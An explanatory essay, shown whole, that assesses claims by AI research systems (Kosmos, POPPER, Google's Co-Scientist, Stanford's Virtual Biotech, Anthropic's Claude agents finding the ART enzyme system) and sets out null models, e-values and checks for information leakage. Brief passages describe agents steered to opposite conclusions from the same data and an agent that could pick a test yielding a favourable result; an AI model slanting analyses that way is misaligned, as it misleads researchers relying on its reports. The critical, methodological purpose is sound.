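Kosmos also proposed that the activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour predicts how long a patient stays free of recurrence after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat scored each of 248 patients by averaging the activity of the 12 genes, then evaluated the score in two ways.

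The concordance index measures how well the score ranks patients. Among pairs of patients where it is known whose cancer came back first, it is the share in which that patient had the higher score. Random guessing would give 0.5, so 0.613 is a modest success. About 83 of the 5,000 random signatures did at least as well.

A hazard ratio of 2.46 means that a patient whose score is one unit higher has about two and a half times the rate of recurrence at any given moment. About 1,870 random signatures had an effect at least that large, so Nusrat and Nusrat classed the whole claim as ambiguous.

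The two measures may disagree for technical reasons. A hazard ratio depends on the unit in which the score is measured. If a random signature's score barely differs between patients, one unit is much larger than those differences, and the hazard ratio can be very large even though the signature ranks patients poorly. Dividing each score by its spread before fitting the model would remove this problem, but the audit's methods describe no such step. The auditors also counted random signatures that predicted in either direction for the hazard ratio, but only those that predicted in the same direction for concordance. Counting both directions for concordance would roughly double its p-value to about 0.03.

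The concordance result is therefore the better guide, and it suggests a weak signal. The audit's abstract concludes that the score "does not capture a prognostic signal", but its results section reports a genuine one, which fits the numbers better. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the score mostly reflects cell division, but they did not test this. Venet and colleagues tested breast-cancer signatures for this by building an index of cell division from genes that rise and fall with a known marker of it, then removing its influence from the data. Most of the signatures lost nearly all their predictive power. The same check on the 12 genes would show whether the score adds any predictive power to a measure of cell division.

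### Picking a gene and testing it on the same data

Kosmos named CDO1 after analysing the same 16 lines, but comparing it with random genes treats it as if it had been named before anyone looked at the data. At the rate the audit found, about 78 genes on an array of 20,000 would match CDO1, so a system that searched them all would almost certainly find one.

How much this matters depends on the number of genes Kosmos considered. If every match is luck and the genes vary independently, the chance of at least one match is 5 per cent among 13 candidates, 32 per cent among 100 and 98 per cent among 1,000. Genes often vary together, which makes the effective number of candidates smaller. Nusrat and Nusrat also suggest that the literature on metabolism and stress may have led Kosmos to CDO1, in which case the list of candidates could have been short. A reader could check its length in the trajectories.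 Correcting for the five tests in the audit would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which CDO1 still passes, but that correction leaves out the tests Kosmos ran earlier.

A system can also select among analyses of a single claim. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find none. Both used defensible methods, but the first found a link (p = 0.0006) and the second found no significant link (p = 0.855). Reviewers may not notice such choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different personas reached opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 78 per cent of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts.

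One remedy is to repeat the whole search in the null model, as with the shuffled liver samples. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a 36-gene signature derived from a pool of 225 genes. The researchers drew over five million random pools of 225 genes and put each through the same selection procedure. Of the resulting signatures, 1,138 were significantly associated with outcome in each of three groups of patients. None of these was significant in a fourth group after correction for the number of tests.

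The fourth group served as a held-out dataset, one that played no part in choosing the claim. For CDO1, as for the flippases, a team would fix the claim and the test before opening data on new cell lines. The team would run one test without searching, so an ordinary p-value could be interpreted in the usual way. Fixing the direction also halves the number of chance matches, as *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* points out. The paper also reports that signatures tuned by an algorithm on one group of patients reached hazard ratios above 20 but were useless in other groups.

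They argue that a random signature will likewise fail in new patients, but this is true only when its success was luck. Venet and colleagues found that published signatures kept almost the same ranking in a second group of patients, because cell division predicts outcome in both. CDO1 has a similar weakness. Kosmos linked the induced module to Basal-like lines, which belong to one subtype of breast cancer, so any gene that marks this subtype might correlate with the module in every dataset. The new data should include enough Basal-like lines to test CDO1 within that subtype.

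Sixteen new lines would probably be too few. With the original 16, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.31 to 0.89, and the true value is probably below 0.70 because a search tends to pick genes whose correlations were high partly by chance. If the true correlation is 0.5, a new set of 16 lines would detect it only about half the time. A team would need about 29 lines for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

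### POPPER and successive attempts to falsify a claim

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, a system that automatically chooses tests of a hypothesis and keeps count of the evidence. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. One agent works out something that should be true of the data if the hypothesis is wrong, and proposes a test of it. A second language model rejects tests that aren't relevant enough to the hypothesis. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value. POPPER repeats this until the evidence is strong enough or it reaches a limit on the number of tests.

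Trying several tests and stopping at the first success would normally produce many false positives. POPPER avoids this by turning each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payout from a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis, in which the gambler can't expect to make money if the hypothesis is true.

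The conversion is *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, which fits the published example, this becomes *e* = 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 1 then gives an e-value of 0.5, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. When the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is 1.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the process with the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system:

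| Round | Evidence tested | p-value | e-value | Published running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Variants that affect ZAP70 activity | none | none | none |
| 4 | Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. If a gambler starts with 1 and every bet is fair or worse given what has already happened, the total still averages at most 1, whenever the gambler chooses to stop. A gambler who stops at 10 can't get there in more than a tenth of games, because those games alone would bring the average above 1. So if POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the product reaches 10, it accepts a false one at most 10 per cent of the time. In general, it stops at 1/α to keep the false-positive rate at or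 below α. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) names the result that makes this hold at every step of a sequence, Ville's inequality.

ZAP70 passed with a combined e-value of 30.78. The three e-values in the table multiply to about 61, twice the published total, which would make sense if POPPER scored the missing third test as a p-value of 1. Both figures are well above the threshold of 10. That threshold is strict for a single test, which can reach it only with a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

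### How well POPPER works

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from published research and on claims about which genes regulate two immune proteins. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of the data so that no real relationship remained. At α = 0.1, POPPER accepted 8.2 to 10.3 per cent of these false hypotheses across three benchmarks, and 58 to 64 per cent of the true ones. Without the relevance check, the false-positive rate on the two sets of immune claims rose to 30 and 34 per cent. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 had a larger effect, with POPPER accepting 78 per cent of the false claims about interleukin-2.

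Shuffling removes associations due to shared causes along with those due to real effects, so these rates measure how well POPPER guards against chance findings, not how often it would mistake a marker of a cancer subtype for a cause. The comparison with people is also limited. Nine participants worked on nine true and nine false hypotheses, and POPPER had similar error rates while finishing 9.7 times faster. With so few hypotheses, one mistake changes a rate by 11 percentage points. Two of the participants also called themselves beginners at analysing genetic data.

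The mathematical guarantee also requires POPPER to choose each test without having seen the data it will use. The agent that designs the tests sees only column names and short descriptions, but the agent that runs them inspects the data before choosing a statistical method, so it could choose one that gives a favourable result. Huang and colleagues found no sign of this in 128 failed runs. In the conference version of the POPPER paper, they also warn that a language model's training data may include information about a public dataset that reveals which test will succeed.

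Each p-value must also be valid, because POPPER multiplies the results whether or not they are. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 425 tasks in which an agent must choose a statistical test, run it and report a p-value. One task was to determine whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still used an ordinary linear regression, and it reported a significant link. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant link. In POPPER, a single mistake like this could be enough to push a false hypothesis past the threshold.

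Even when POPPER works as intended, its guarantee applies to each hypothesis separately. If a team gives it 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them false, it may accept 90 of the false ones at α = 0.1. If it also detects 60 per cent of the 100 true ones, 90 of the 150 accepted hypotheses would be false.

E-values can control this too, through a procedure called e-BH that limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted. With 20 hypotheses and a limit of 10 per cent, a hypothesis accepted alone needs an e-value of at least 200, while five accepted together need at least 40 each. Huang and colleagues left this extension for later work, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies the approach to the many failures that automated tests of AI models report.

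POPPER has so far tested only stored data. Its design allows for laboratory experiments, but Fa and Culjak noted in April 2026 that nobody had yet used it for them. A team could still use its arithmetic to check the CDO1 claim. The audit's p-value of 0.0039 converts to an e-value of 8, just short of the threshold of 10, but that result shouldn't count because Kosmos chose the gene from the same data. If two new datasets gave p-values of 0.02 and 0.01, their e-values of 3.5 and 5 would multiply to about 18 and pass the threshold, provided the team had fixed both tests before opening either dataset.

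## Co-Scientist and the Virtual Biotech: agreement with what people had already found

A null model shows whether chance could have produced a result, but not whether an AI research system worked the result out or picked it up from somebody else's work. The difference matters when a system's claim matches something scientists already know. People tend to take the match as proof that the claim is true, that the system is good at science, or both, but how much it proves depends on what the system had read.

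Google's Co-Scientist gave an explanation that a London laboratory had reached but not yet published. Stanford University's Virtual Biotech designed a cancer drug that, according to one headline, Merck then confirmed. Both matches are real, but they are weaker evidence than the announcements suggest.

### A puzzle about bacterial DNA

Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini language models. A scientist gives it a goal in plain words, and it returns a ranked list of hypotheses. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, describes how the agents produce their first ideas within 15 minutes, then criticise and improve them over hours or days. They can search papers and databases and use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The agents rank the hypotheses through contests, much as chess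 players are ranked, and judge the contests themselves. A top rank therefore reflects the agents' own judgement and adds no outside evidence for the hypothesis.

*Nature* published *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* on 19 May 2026, alongside a paper on Robin. The Co-Scientist paper covers three test problems: drugs for leukaemia, drug targets for liver scarring, and a question José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London had asked about bacteria.

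The bacterial question concerns bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria and injects the DNA. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs), spread from cell to cell by using phage parts. Most PICIs take nearly everything they need from a phage. Capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs) carry genes for their own small capsids and pack their DNA into them, but have no genes for a tail. The puzzle was why cf-PICIs occur in many species of bacteria when a phage tail usually fits only a narrow range of hosts.

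In *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Penadés and Costa explain how they solved it. For years they had bacteria that produced plenty of capsids full of cf-PICI DNA, yet the DNA didn't move into other bacteria. They blamed the recipient strains and kept trying new ones. Then a student began deleting the donor bacteria's dormant phages one at a time. Deleting one stopped the transfer even though the cf-PICI still became active. The team realised that one phage might activate the cf-PICI while another supplied the tail.

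Their explanation is that bursting cells release capsids without tails. Outside the cell, these capsids join loose tails from various phages, and the tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

### What the system had and what it answered

In 2024 the Imperial team described the puzzle to Co-Scientist, with a little background and none of their unpublished data. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that Co-Scientist returned five explanations within two days, and that the top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs use the tails of different phages. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

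The manuscript is unlikely to have leaked. Costa says the team kept the work secret because they wanted to patent the hybrid particles, which might deliver treatments to a wider range of bacteria than ordinary phages can.

The team chose this question because they knew the answer. Costa had first asked the system how bacteria begin conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA from one cell to another, and realised that testing its best idea would take months. The team could judge its answer to a solved problem at once. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés presents using a solved problem as the way to test the platform.

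The objection concerns a 2023 paper by the team, which Co-Scientist was given. The paper described how cf-PICIs steal "bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", so Co-Scientist did not have to discover that they use phage tails. At the time, the team thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell.

The table separates the explanation into its parts, using the New Scientist article and the podcast interview.

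| Part of the explanation | Public before the test? | In Co-Scientist's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs take tails from phages | Yes, in the 2023 paper | Yes |
| A tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter | Yes, for many years | Yes |
| Loose capsids and tails can join when mixed | Yes, for 50 years or more | No |
| cf-PICIs use tails from different phages, which widens their range | No | Yes, ranked first |
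| Cells release cf-PICI capsids without tails, which join loose tails outside | No | No |

Co-Scientist therefore took one new step, from "phage tails" to "tails from different phages". That step answered the question, but the *Nature* paper overstates the result in claiming that the answer "precisely matched" the main discovery. The system did not explain how a capsid meets a foreign tail. Penadés described its reply as "crap" when the team asked how the particles would form.

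Penadés acknowledged to New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and he credits the system with putting them together. He and his colleagues had known the same pieces for years but hadn't combined them, because they assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell already has its tail. He also points out that none of the other AI systems they tried found the answer, and some missed it even when given the new paper that described it.

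This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the 2023 paper gave the whole answer away, but it is weaker as evidence of insight. The New Scientist article suggests that Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the apparent limit on where the tails came from, and the poor follow-up answer fits that suggestion. The people who wrote the question also knew the answer, so they may have unintentionally left out distracting facts or chosen helpful ones. A better test would have someone who doesn't know the answer write the background, and would repeat the run with and without the 2023 paper.

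*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI can act as a "creative engine". The evidence better fits Penadés's more modest description on the podcast, where he says the system connected dots without the bias of specialists.

### The other hypotheses and a failed test

A team that didn't know the answer would have had five hypotheses to test and only the system's ranking to choose between them. One was that cf-PICI capsids might bind to bacteria directly, without a tail. The Imperial team could reject it because their experiments had already shown that a tail was essential. Another was that cf-PICIs also spread by conjugation. Neither Penadés nor Costa had considered this, and they have begun to test it.

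Costa suggests that such a list could have cut the share of failed experiments from perhaps 90 per cent to 50 per cent and saved six months or a year. He gives these figures as an illustration and concedes that it's hard to say afterwards which experiments the team would have skipped. All five hypotheses were easy to test, which is less common in other fields. Penadés calls the cf-PICI question a lucky choice because all the pieces were available and the experiments were simple.

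The team tried the same kind of test on another unpublished result, and this time Co-Scientist was wrong. They asked it why plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass around, usually lack the short sequence that would let phages carry them. The team had concluded that plasmids do better when they don't move too much. Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which Penadés found well argued but wrong, mostly followed the view in most of the literature that plasmids are selfish elements that spread whenever they can.

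One success and one failure are too few to give a success rate, but together they show when agreement is informative. By Bayes' rule, a proposal changes the odds on a claim like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the proposal if the claim is true ÷ chance of the proposal if it is false)

Suppose a team gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. If the system proposes such claims 60 per cent of the time when they are true and 20 per cent when they are false, the likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. But if the system would draw the same idea from the literature whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. With the plasmids, a strong but mistaken tradition in the literature made wrong proposals likely.

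The evidence for the cf-PICI mechanism comes almost entirely from laboratory work rather than from Co-Scientist. The team found that swapping two proteins that join the capsid to the tail, the adapter and the connector, changed which tails a capsid could use. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* lists the experimental study and the Co-Scientist study as separate papers in *Cell*, and only the experimental study tests the biology.

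### Tests on leukaemia cells and liver tissue

For the other two problems, researchers asked Co-Scientist for ideas that nobody involved had already tested, so they had to be checked with new experiments. One request was for existing drugs that might be worth reusing against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Specialists reviewed the suggestions and chose some to test on leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory, and these drugs inhibited the cells.

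Specialists filtered the list, so they deserve part of the credit for that result. Also, many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, especially those developed for other cancers. To judge the list, a team would need to compare it with drugs drawn at random from the same classes, much as Nusrat and Nusrat compared CDO1 with random genes. The team would also need to show that the listed drugs spare healthy blood cells at the same dose.

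Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, led the liver study, which included a comparison with human choices. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that his team gave Co-Scientist a single prompt, asking how drugs might reduce scarring by acting on epigenomic mechanisms. These are chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. The team then tested drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of laboratory-grown tissue made here of several kinds of human liver cell. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* describes how they used repeated image analysis to measure both scarring and toxicity in the same organoids.

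Two of the three drugs that Co-Scientist selected showed promise, while neither of the two that Peltz selected did, although more published evidence supported his. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat, one of Co-Scientist's two promising drugs, blocked 91 per cent of a damage response. Vorinostat is already approved to treat a type of lymphoma.

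The comparison is too small to show that the system chooses better than Peltz. The two drugs that worked could have been any of ten possible pairs among the five tested. Three of those pairs consist only of Co-Scientist's picks, so a result this favourable would occur 30 per cent of the time by luck alone. The 91 per cent figure describes one response in an organoid and doesn't predict how much scarring a patient would lose.

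Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics raised a different objection, telling New Scientist that the drugs were all well established as antifibrotic and that there was "nothing new here". If he is right, the experiments still support the drugs, since the organoid results agree with earlier evidence, but the claim that Co-Scientist's hypothesis was new is weaker. A team hoping to treat patients should still check the earlier studies, because they may explain why nobody has turned these drugs into a treatment for liver scarring.

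### Patterns in 55,984 clinical trials

The Virtual Biotech comes from James Zou's group at Stanford. A "Chief Scientific Officer" agent divides each question among agents that specialise in fields such as genetics, chemistry or clinical data, then combines their answers. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry, *The Virtual Biotech*, classes the system as semi-autonomous because human scientists remain involved. The group posted a preprint in February 2026, and *Science* published the work in September.

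In its largest project, the system looked for features of drug targets associated with success in clinical trials. Some press reports say it studied 37,075 trials, and others say about 50,000. The preprint, *The Virtual Biotech*, reports 55,984 trials and more than 37,000 agents that recorded trial outcomes. Those agents turned each trial record into structured data and linked the drug's target to genetic and other biological information, so the system could compare the outcomes of drugs with different kinds of target.

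Drugs whose targets are active mainly in particular cell types were 40 per cent more likely to pass phase 1, the first stage of testing in people, and 48 per cent more likely to reach the market. They also had 32 per cent fewer adverse events.

Readers need a starting rate to interpret percentages like these. If half of the other drugs pass phase 1, then "40 per cent more likely" means that 70 per cent of the favoured drugs pass. If the figure instead describes odds, as is common in such analyses, only 58 per cent pass. A team that wants to use the result should find out whether the figure describes probability or odds.

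The pattern is plausible because a drug that acts on few types of cell has fewer places to do harm. But nobody assigned targets to drugs at random, so drugs with cell-specific targets probably differ from other drugs in other ways too. Many cancer drugs act on processes that most dividing cells share. They also have high failure rates and severe side effects, and patients with advanced cancer have many adverse events whatever they take. A comparison that mixes cancer with other diseases could therefore make cell-specific targets look safer than they are. Antibodies and pills also differ in both their usual targets and their success rates. Companies may also spend more money and run better trials on targets they understand well.

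The 55,984 trials provide fewer than 55,984 independent pieces of evidence about targets, because hundreds of them may test drugs against the same popular target. An analyst can partly correct for this by comparing drugs of the same type for the same disease and giving each target equal weight. The agents' labels also need checking, because if an agent has information that a drug eventually reached the market, it may record an unclear early trial as a success. People could label a random sample of trials without seeing the drug's name or later history, then compare their labels with the agents'.

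This finding also agrees with earlier work by human researchers. In 2024 Emma Dann and colleagues reported, from single-cell data on 30 diseases, that drug targets active in specific cell types in the relevant tissue were more likely to succeed in trials. The agreement makes the association more credible, but the two analyses are only partly independent because both use past results for many of the same drugs. Neither can show that choosing a cell-specific target causes a drug to succeed. A stronger test would be to fix the prediction now and check it against drugs that enter trials later.

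### The B7-H3 conjugate and Merck

The Virtual Biotech also proposed an antibody-drug conjugate against B7-H3, a protein on the cell surface of many tumours. An antibody-drug conjugate is an antibody linked to a cell-killing drug. The antibody attaches to the tumour cell, which takes in the conjugate and releases the drug. The system had an information cut-off of January 2025, and its supporters treat later results from Merck as independent validation. VentureBeat claims in the headline of *Stanford is running 37,000 AI agents as a virtual biotech* that Merck "independently confirmed" one of the system's drug designs.

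Trial registries and company announcements show that B7-H3 conjugates were in patients well before the cut-off:

- MacroGenics began testing one, now called vobramitamab duocarmazine, in 2018.
- Daiichi Sankyo began testing ifinatamab deruxtecan in 2019. Merck bought a share of the rights in October 2023.
- GSK licensed another, HS-20093, from the Chinese company Hansoh in December 2023, when it was already in clinical trials.

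In September 2024 researchers also publicly presented interim results from a phase 2 trial of ifinatamab deruxtecan in small-cell lung cancer. Tumours shrank substantially in 54.8 per cent of the 42 patients who received the higher dose. A phase 3 trial began that year. Anyone who searched for B7-H3 in December 2024 would have found a drug associated with Merck in late-stage testing.

Merck ran its experiments independently of Stanford, but the Stanford system drew on a public record that Merck and its partner had helped to create. The cut-off excluded later results, but the idea, the drug and the early evidence that it worked were still available to the system. Later data strengthen the case for B7-H3 conjugates. In September 2025 researchers reported responses in 48.2 per cent of 137 patients at the chosen dose. These results confirm a bet that several companies had made years before the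 Virtual Biotech existed.

From the information available in January 2025, the system reached a conclusion that well-funded experts also held. That agreement is a modest result, but it is a reasonable check that the system can weigh evidence sensibly. The system might deserve more credit for details that nobody had published by then, such as which patients would benefit, which cell-killing drug to attach or which side effect to expect. Those details would count as forecasts only if they were in a dated record and someone scored the wrong ones along with the right ones.

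### How to cross-reference a finding

A team can do most of the following in a few days, before it pays for any experiment. Someone who did not run the AI system should do the searching, because the person who ran it will often hope the finding is new.

1. Write the claim at several levels of detail, and find the earliest public source for each. "B7-H3 is a cancer target", "a B7-H3 conjugate can treat lung cancer" and "this antibody with this attached drug will work in these patients" may have very different dates. With cf-PICIs, the same exercise separates the use of phage tails, public in 2023, from the use of different phages' tails.

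2. List every name for each thing in the claim. B7-H3 is also CD276, and ifinatamab deruxtecan appears as DS-7300, I-DXd and MK-2400. Vorinostat appears in older papers as SAHA. Search preprints, theses and conference abstracts as well as journals, and add words such as "toxicity", "no effect" and "discontinued" to find evidence against the claim. Then search again without the system's own vocabulary, describing the effect in plain terms, since another field may use different words for it.

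3. Search patents by target, drug and disease. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, so a clean search says little about the past year and a half. Patents can also reveal that a company made the molecule and never wrote a paper about it.

4. Search trial registries in several countries, including for trials that stopped early or never started. Look at the date when each entry first appeared and at its earlier versions. A stopped trial may mean that the drug failed, but companies also stop trials for lack of money or patients, so read the stated reason and ask the sponsor if it is vague.

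5. Put all the dates on one line: the earliest sources, the run, the model's training cut-off and any limit on its searches. The training cut-off is the date after which the model's training data contain little or nothing. A limit on searches doesn't erase what the model learned in training, and a system with live search can find a paper published yesterday. Information leakage means that the answer, or a strong hint of it, reached the system by one of these routes. One test is to ask the underlying model the question with its search tools switched off. If it gives the answer, it may have learned it in training. If it doesn't, leakage is still possible, since some models failed to explain cf-PICIs even with the relevant paper in front of them.

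6. Read the prompt and every file that went with it, and mark anything that narrows the answer. Run the system again without the marked parts, several times, and count how often the finding returns. If it disappears when one paper is missing, that paper deserves much of the credit, and the team should check it as closely as the finding itself.

7. Ask two or three specialists about unpublished work, including experiments that failed. Begin with the open question and mention the system's answer only afterwards, so that they don't simply react to it. Penadés did a version of this when he asked Eduardo Rocha, an expert on both satellites and conjugation, whether he had ever considered that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation. Rocha said he never had, which suggests that the idea is new but not that it is true. Ask too whether anyone has shared such results with an AI company or typed them into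 a system, a question that became important in the dispute over a Copenhagen group's unpublished work.

Specialists can't always answer. The Imperial team, for example, were not free to tell an outsider what they knew about the tails before they filed their patent. A team that hears nothing should therefore record the claim as "no earlier work found", with the date of the search, and repeat the search before publishing or filing its own patent.

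## Claude and a viral enzyme system: a pattern whose function is unknown

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

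The repeats attracted attention because they resemble CRISPR, a system that many bacteria use to defend themselves against phages. A CRISPR array holds short pieces of viral DNA between repeats. The cell copies these pieces into RNA guides, which lead a cutting protein to matching DNA. Researchers turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying guides of their own. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a molecular machine that could be a new way to edit genes. In *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, Goel (2026) accurately reports that nobody knows what ART does, but the headline already calls it a gene-editing system.

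### What the agents did and what people chose

People chose the enzyme family, the database and the task. Smartmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* explains that the agents were prompted to find new reverse transcriptase systems and to look for unstudied partner genes next to the enzyme. The prompt didn't mention repeats. Looking next to the enzyme was sensible because bacteria often produce these enzymes together with a partner protein and RNAs encoded at the same place in the genome, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

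Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the figures from Anthropic's preprint:

1. The agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins and recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases.
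2. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes.
3. They filed 19 reports for people to read.

Most news reports round the last two figures to 3,500 and 20.

The discovery of ART began as a side investigation, when a reviewing agent sent another agent to inspect the DNA just ahead of the genes for an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T. It wrote that the DNA was "spectacular" because it could see the repeats "by eye". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared the layout with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

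A conventional search could easily have missed the array. Yoon and colleagues explain that such searches collect relatives of a known system and sort them by features chosen in advance, so nobody notices other features. But one success doesn't show how often agents notice unusual patterns. To measure that, researchers could plant such patterns in a test database and count how many the agents report.

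The full record is too long to read. The 949 agent sessions used 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. That is about 160 million words of ordinary English, which would take more than five years of full-time reading at 250 words a minute. Much of it will be code, data and repeated text. A checker could still read the sessions that led to ART, since an average session would take about eleven hours.

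Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* notes that Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work. They also shaped the search before it began. Anthropic says a single team handles everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. "High-level direction" is therefore a fair description of the 21.5 hours, but less so of the whole project.

### Four claims in one announcement

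Readers could take four claims from the announcement: the pattern exists, nobody had catalogued it, its parts form a working molecular system, and the system could edit genes. There is strong evidence that the pattern exists and almost none that the system could edit genes.

Anyone can check the pattern in the sequences. The arrays have 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat, in units of about 200 letters. Chance is a poor explanation. Even if the repeat were only 15 letters long, a given 15-letter sequence would turn up about once in a billion positions of random DNA, and ART occurs in jumbo phages, whose genomes are large for a virus but only a few hundred thousand letters long. Real DNA isn't random, so a careful analyst would also count repeats in other stretches of the same genomes. The resemblance to CRISPR is weaker, because ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays, and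 Smartmania reports gaps of 120 to 220 letters between repeats, against about 30 in CRISPR.

The claim that nobody had catalogued ART applies only to some of its parts. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described the reverse transcriptase in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring region of non-coding DNA, which doesn't carry instructions for a protein. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with the partner gene and propose that the three parts belong together. The agent's literature search supports this but couldn't cover unpublished work, so a team would also ask specialists, as with the Co-Scientist claims.

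Two findings are evidence that ART is a working system. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They also examined published data on SA1, a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA. Recul describes the two findings as a single laboratory test of infection, which makes Anthropic's own experiments sound more extensive than they were.

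Both results show that this region of the phage's DNA is active, but not what the activity does. A phage may make a lot of RNA from a region just because the region is next to a very active gene. The separate, regular pieces are harder to explain that way, and Yoon and colleagues think they suggest an enzyme directed by many different RNAs. However, Constantin reports that the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Nobody has reported a function for the partner protein either.

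The case that ART could edit genes rests on analogy. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. Those few systems probably aren't representative, because biologists tend to study systems that do something striking to DNA and may have overlooked similar ones that don't. To edit genes, ART would have to find and change a particular DNA sequence, work on new targets that people choose, and function in cells very different from a phage's usual host.

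A team at MIT's McGovern Institute had a better reason to expect this when it found TIGR-Tas, another system of repeats that occurs mostly in phages. The team found it by looking for proteins similar in structure to the part of the CRISPR protein Cas9 that holds the RNA guide. It then showed that TIGR-Tas could cut chosen DNA in human cells. Nobody has reported a comparable experiment with ART.

Comments from outside biologists mostly match this evidence. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, who helped develop CRISPR editing and read the report before publication, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and show neither gene editing nor a mechanism. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks it is a real change for an agent to take a broad instruction and judge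 for itself what matters in the data, but he adds that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

On 11 October, Anthropic posted the preprint on bioRxiv, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed. Anthropic's announcement, as updated on 28 October, still described the function as unknown.

### Experiments that would establish a function

Biologists have worked out the function of a comparable bacterial system called DRT2, which consists of a reverse transcriptase and a neighbouring non-coding RNA. They knew by 2020 that it protects bacteria from phages. Tang, Conte and colleagues (2024) explained how in *De novo gene synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, as did Wilkinson, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA*. When a phage attacks, the enzyme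 copies part of the RNA again and again into one long strand of DNA. The joined repeats form a gene that the bacterium's genome doesn't contain in one piece, so an ordinary search for genes would have missed it. The gene's protein shuts the cell down, which stops the phage from spreading.

The same kinds of experiment could reveal what ART does, though each has its own delays.

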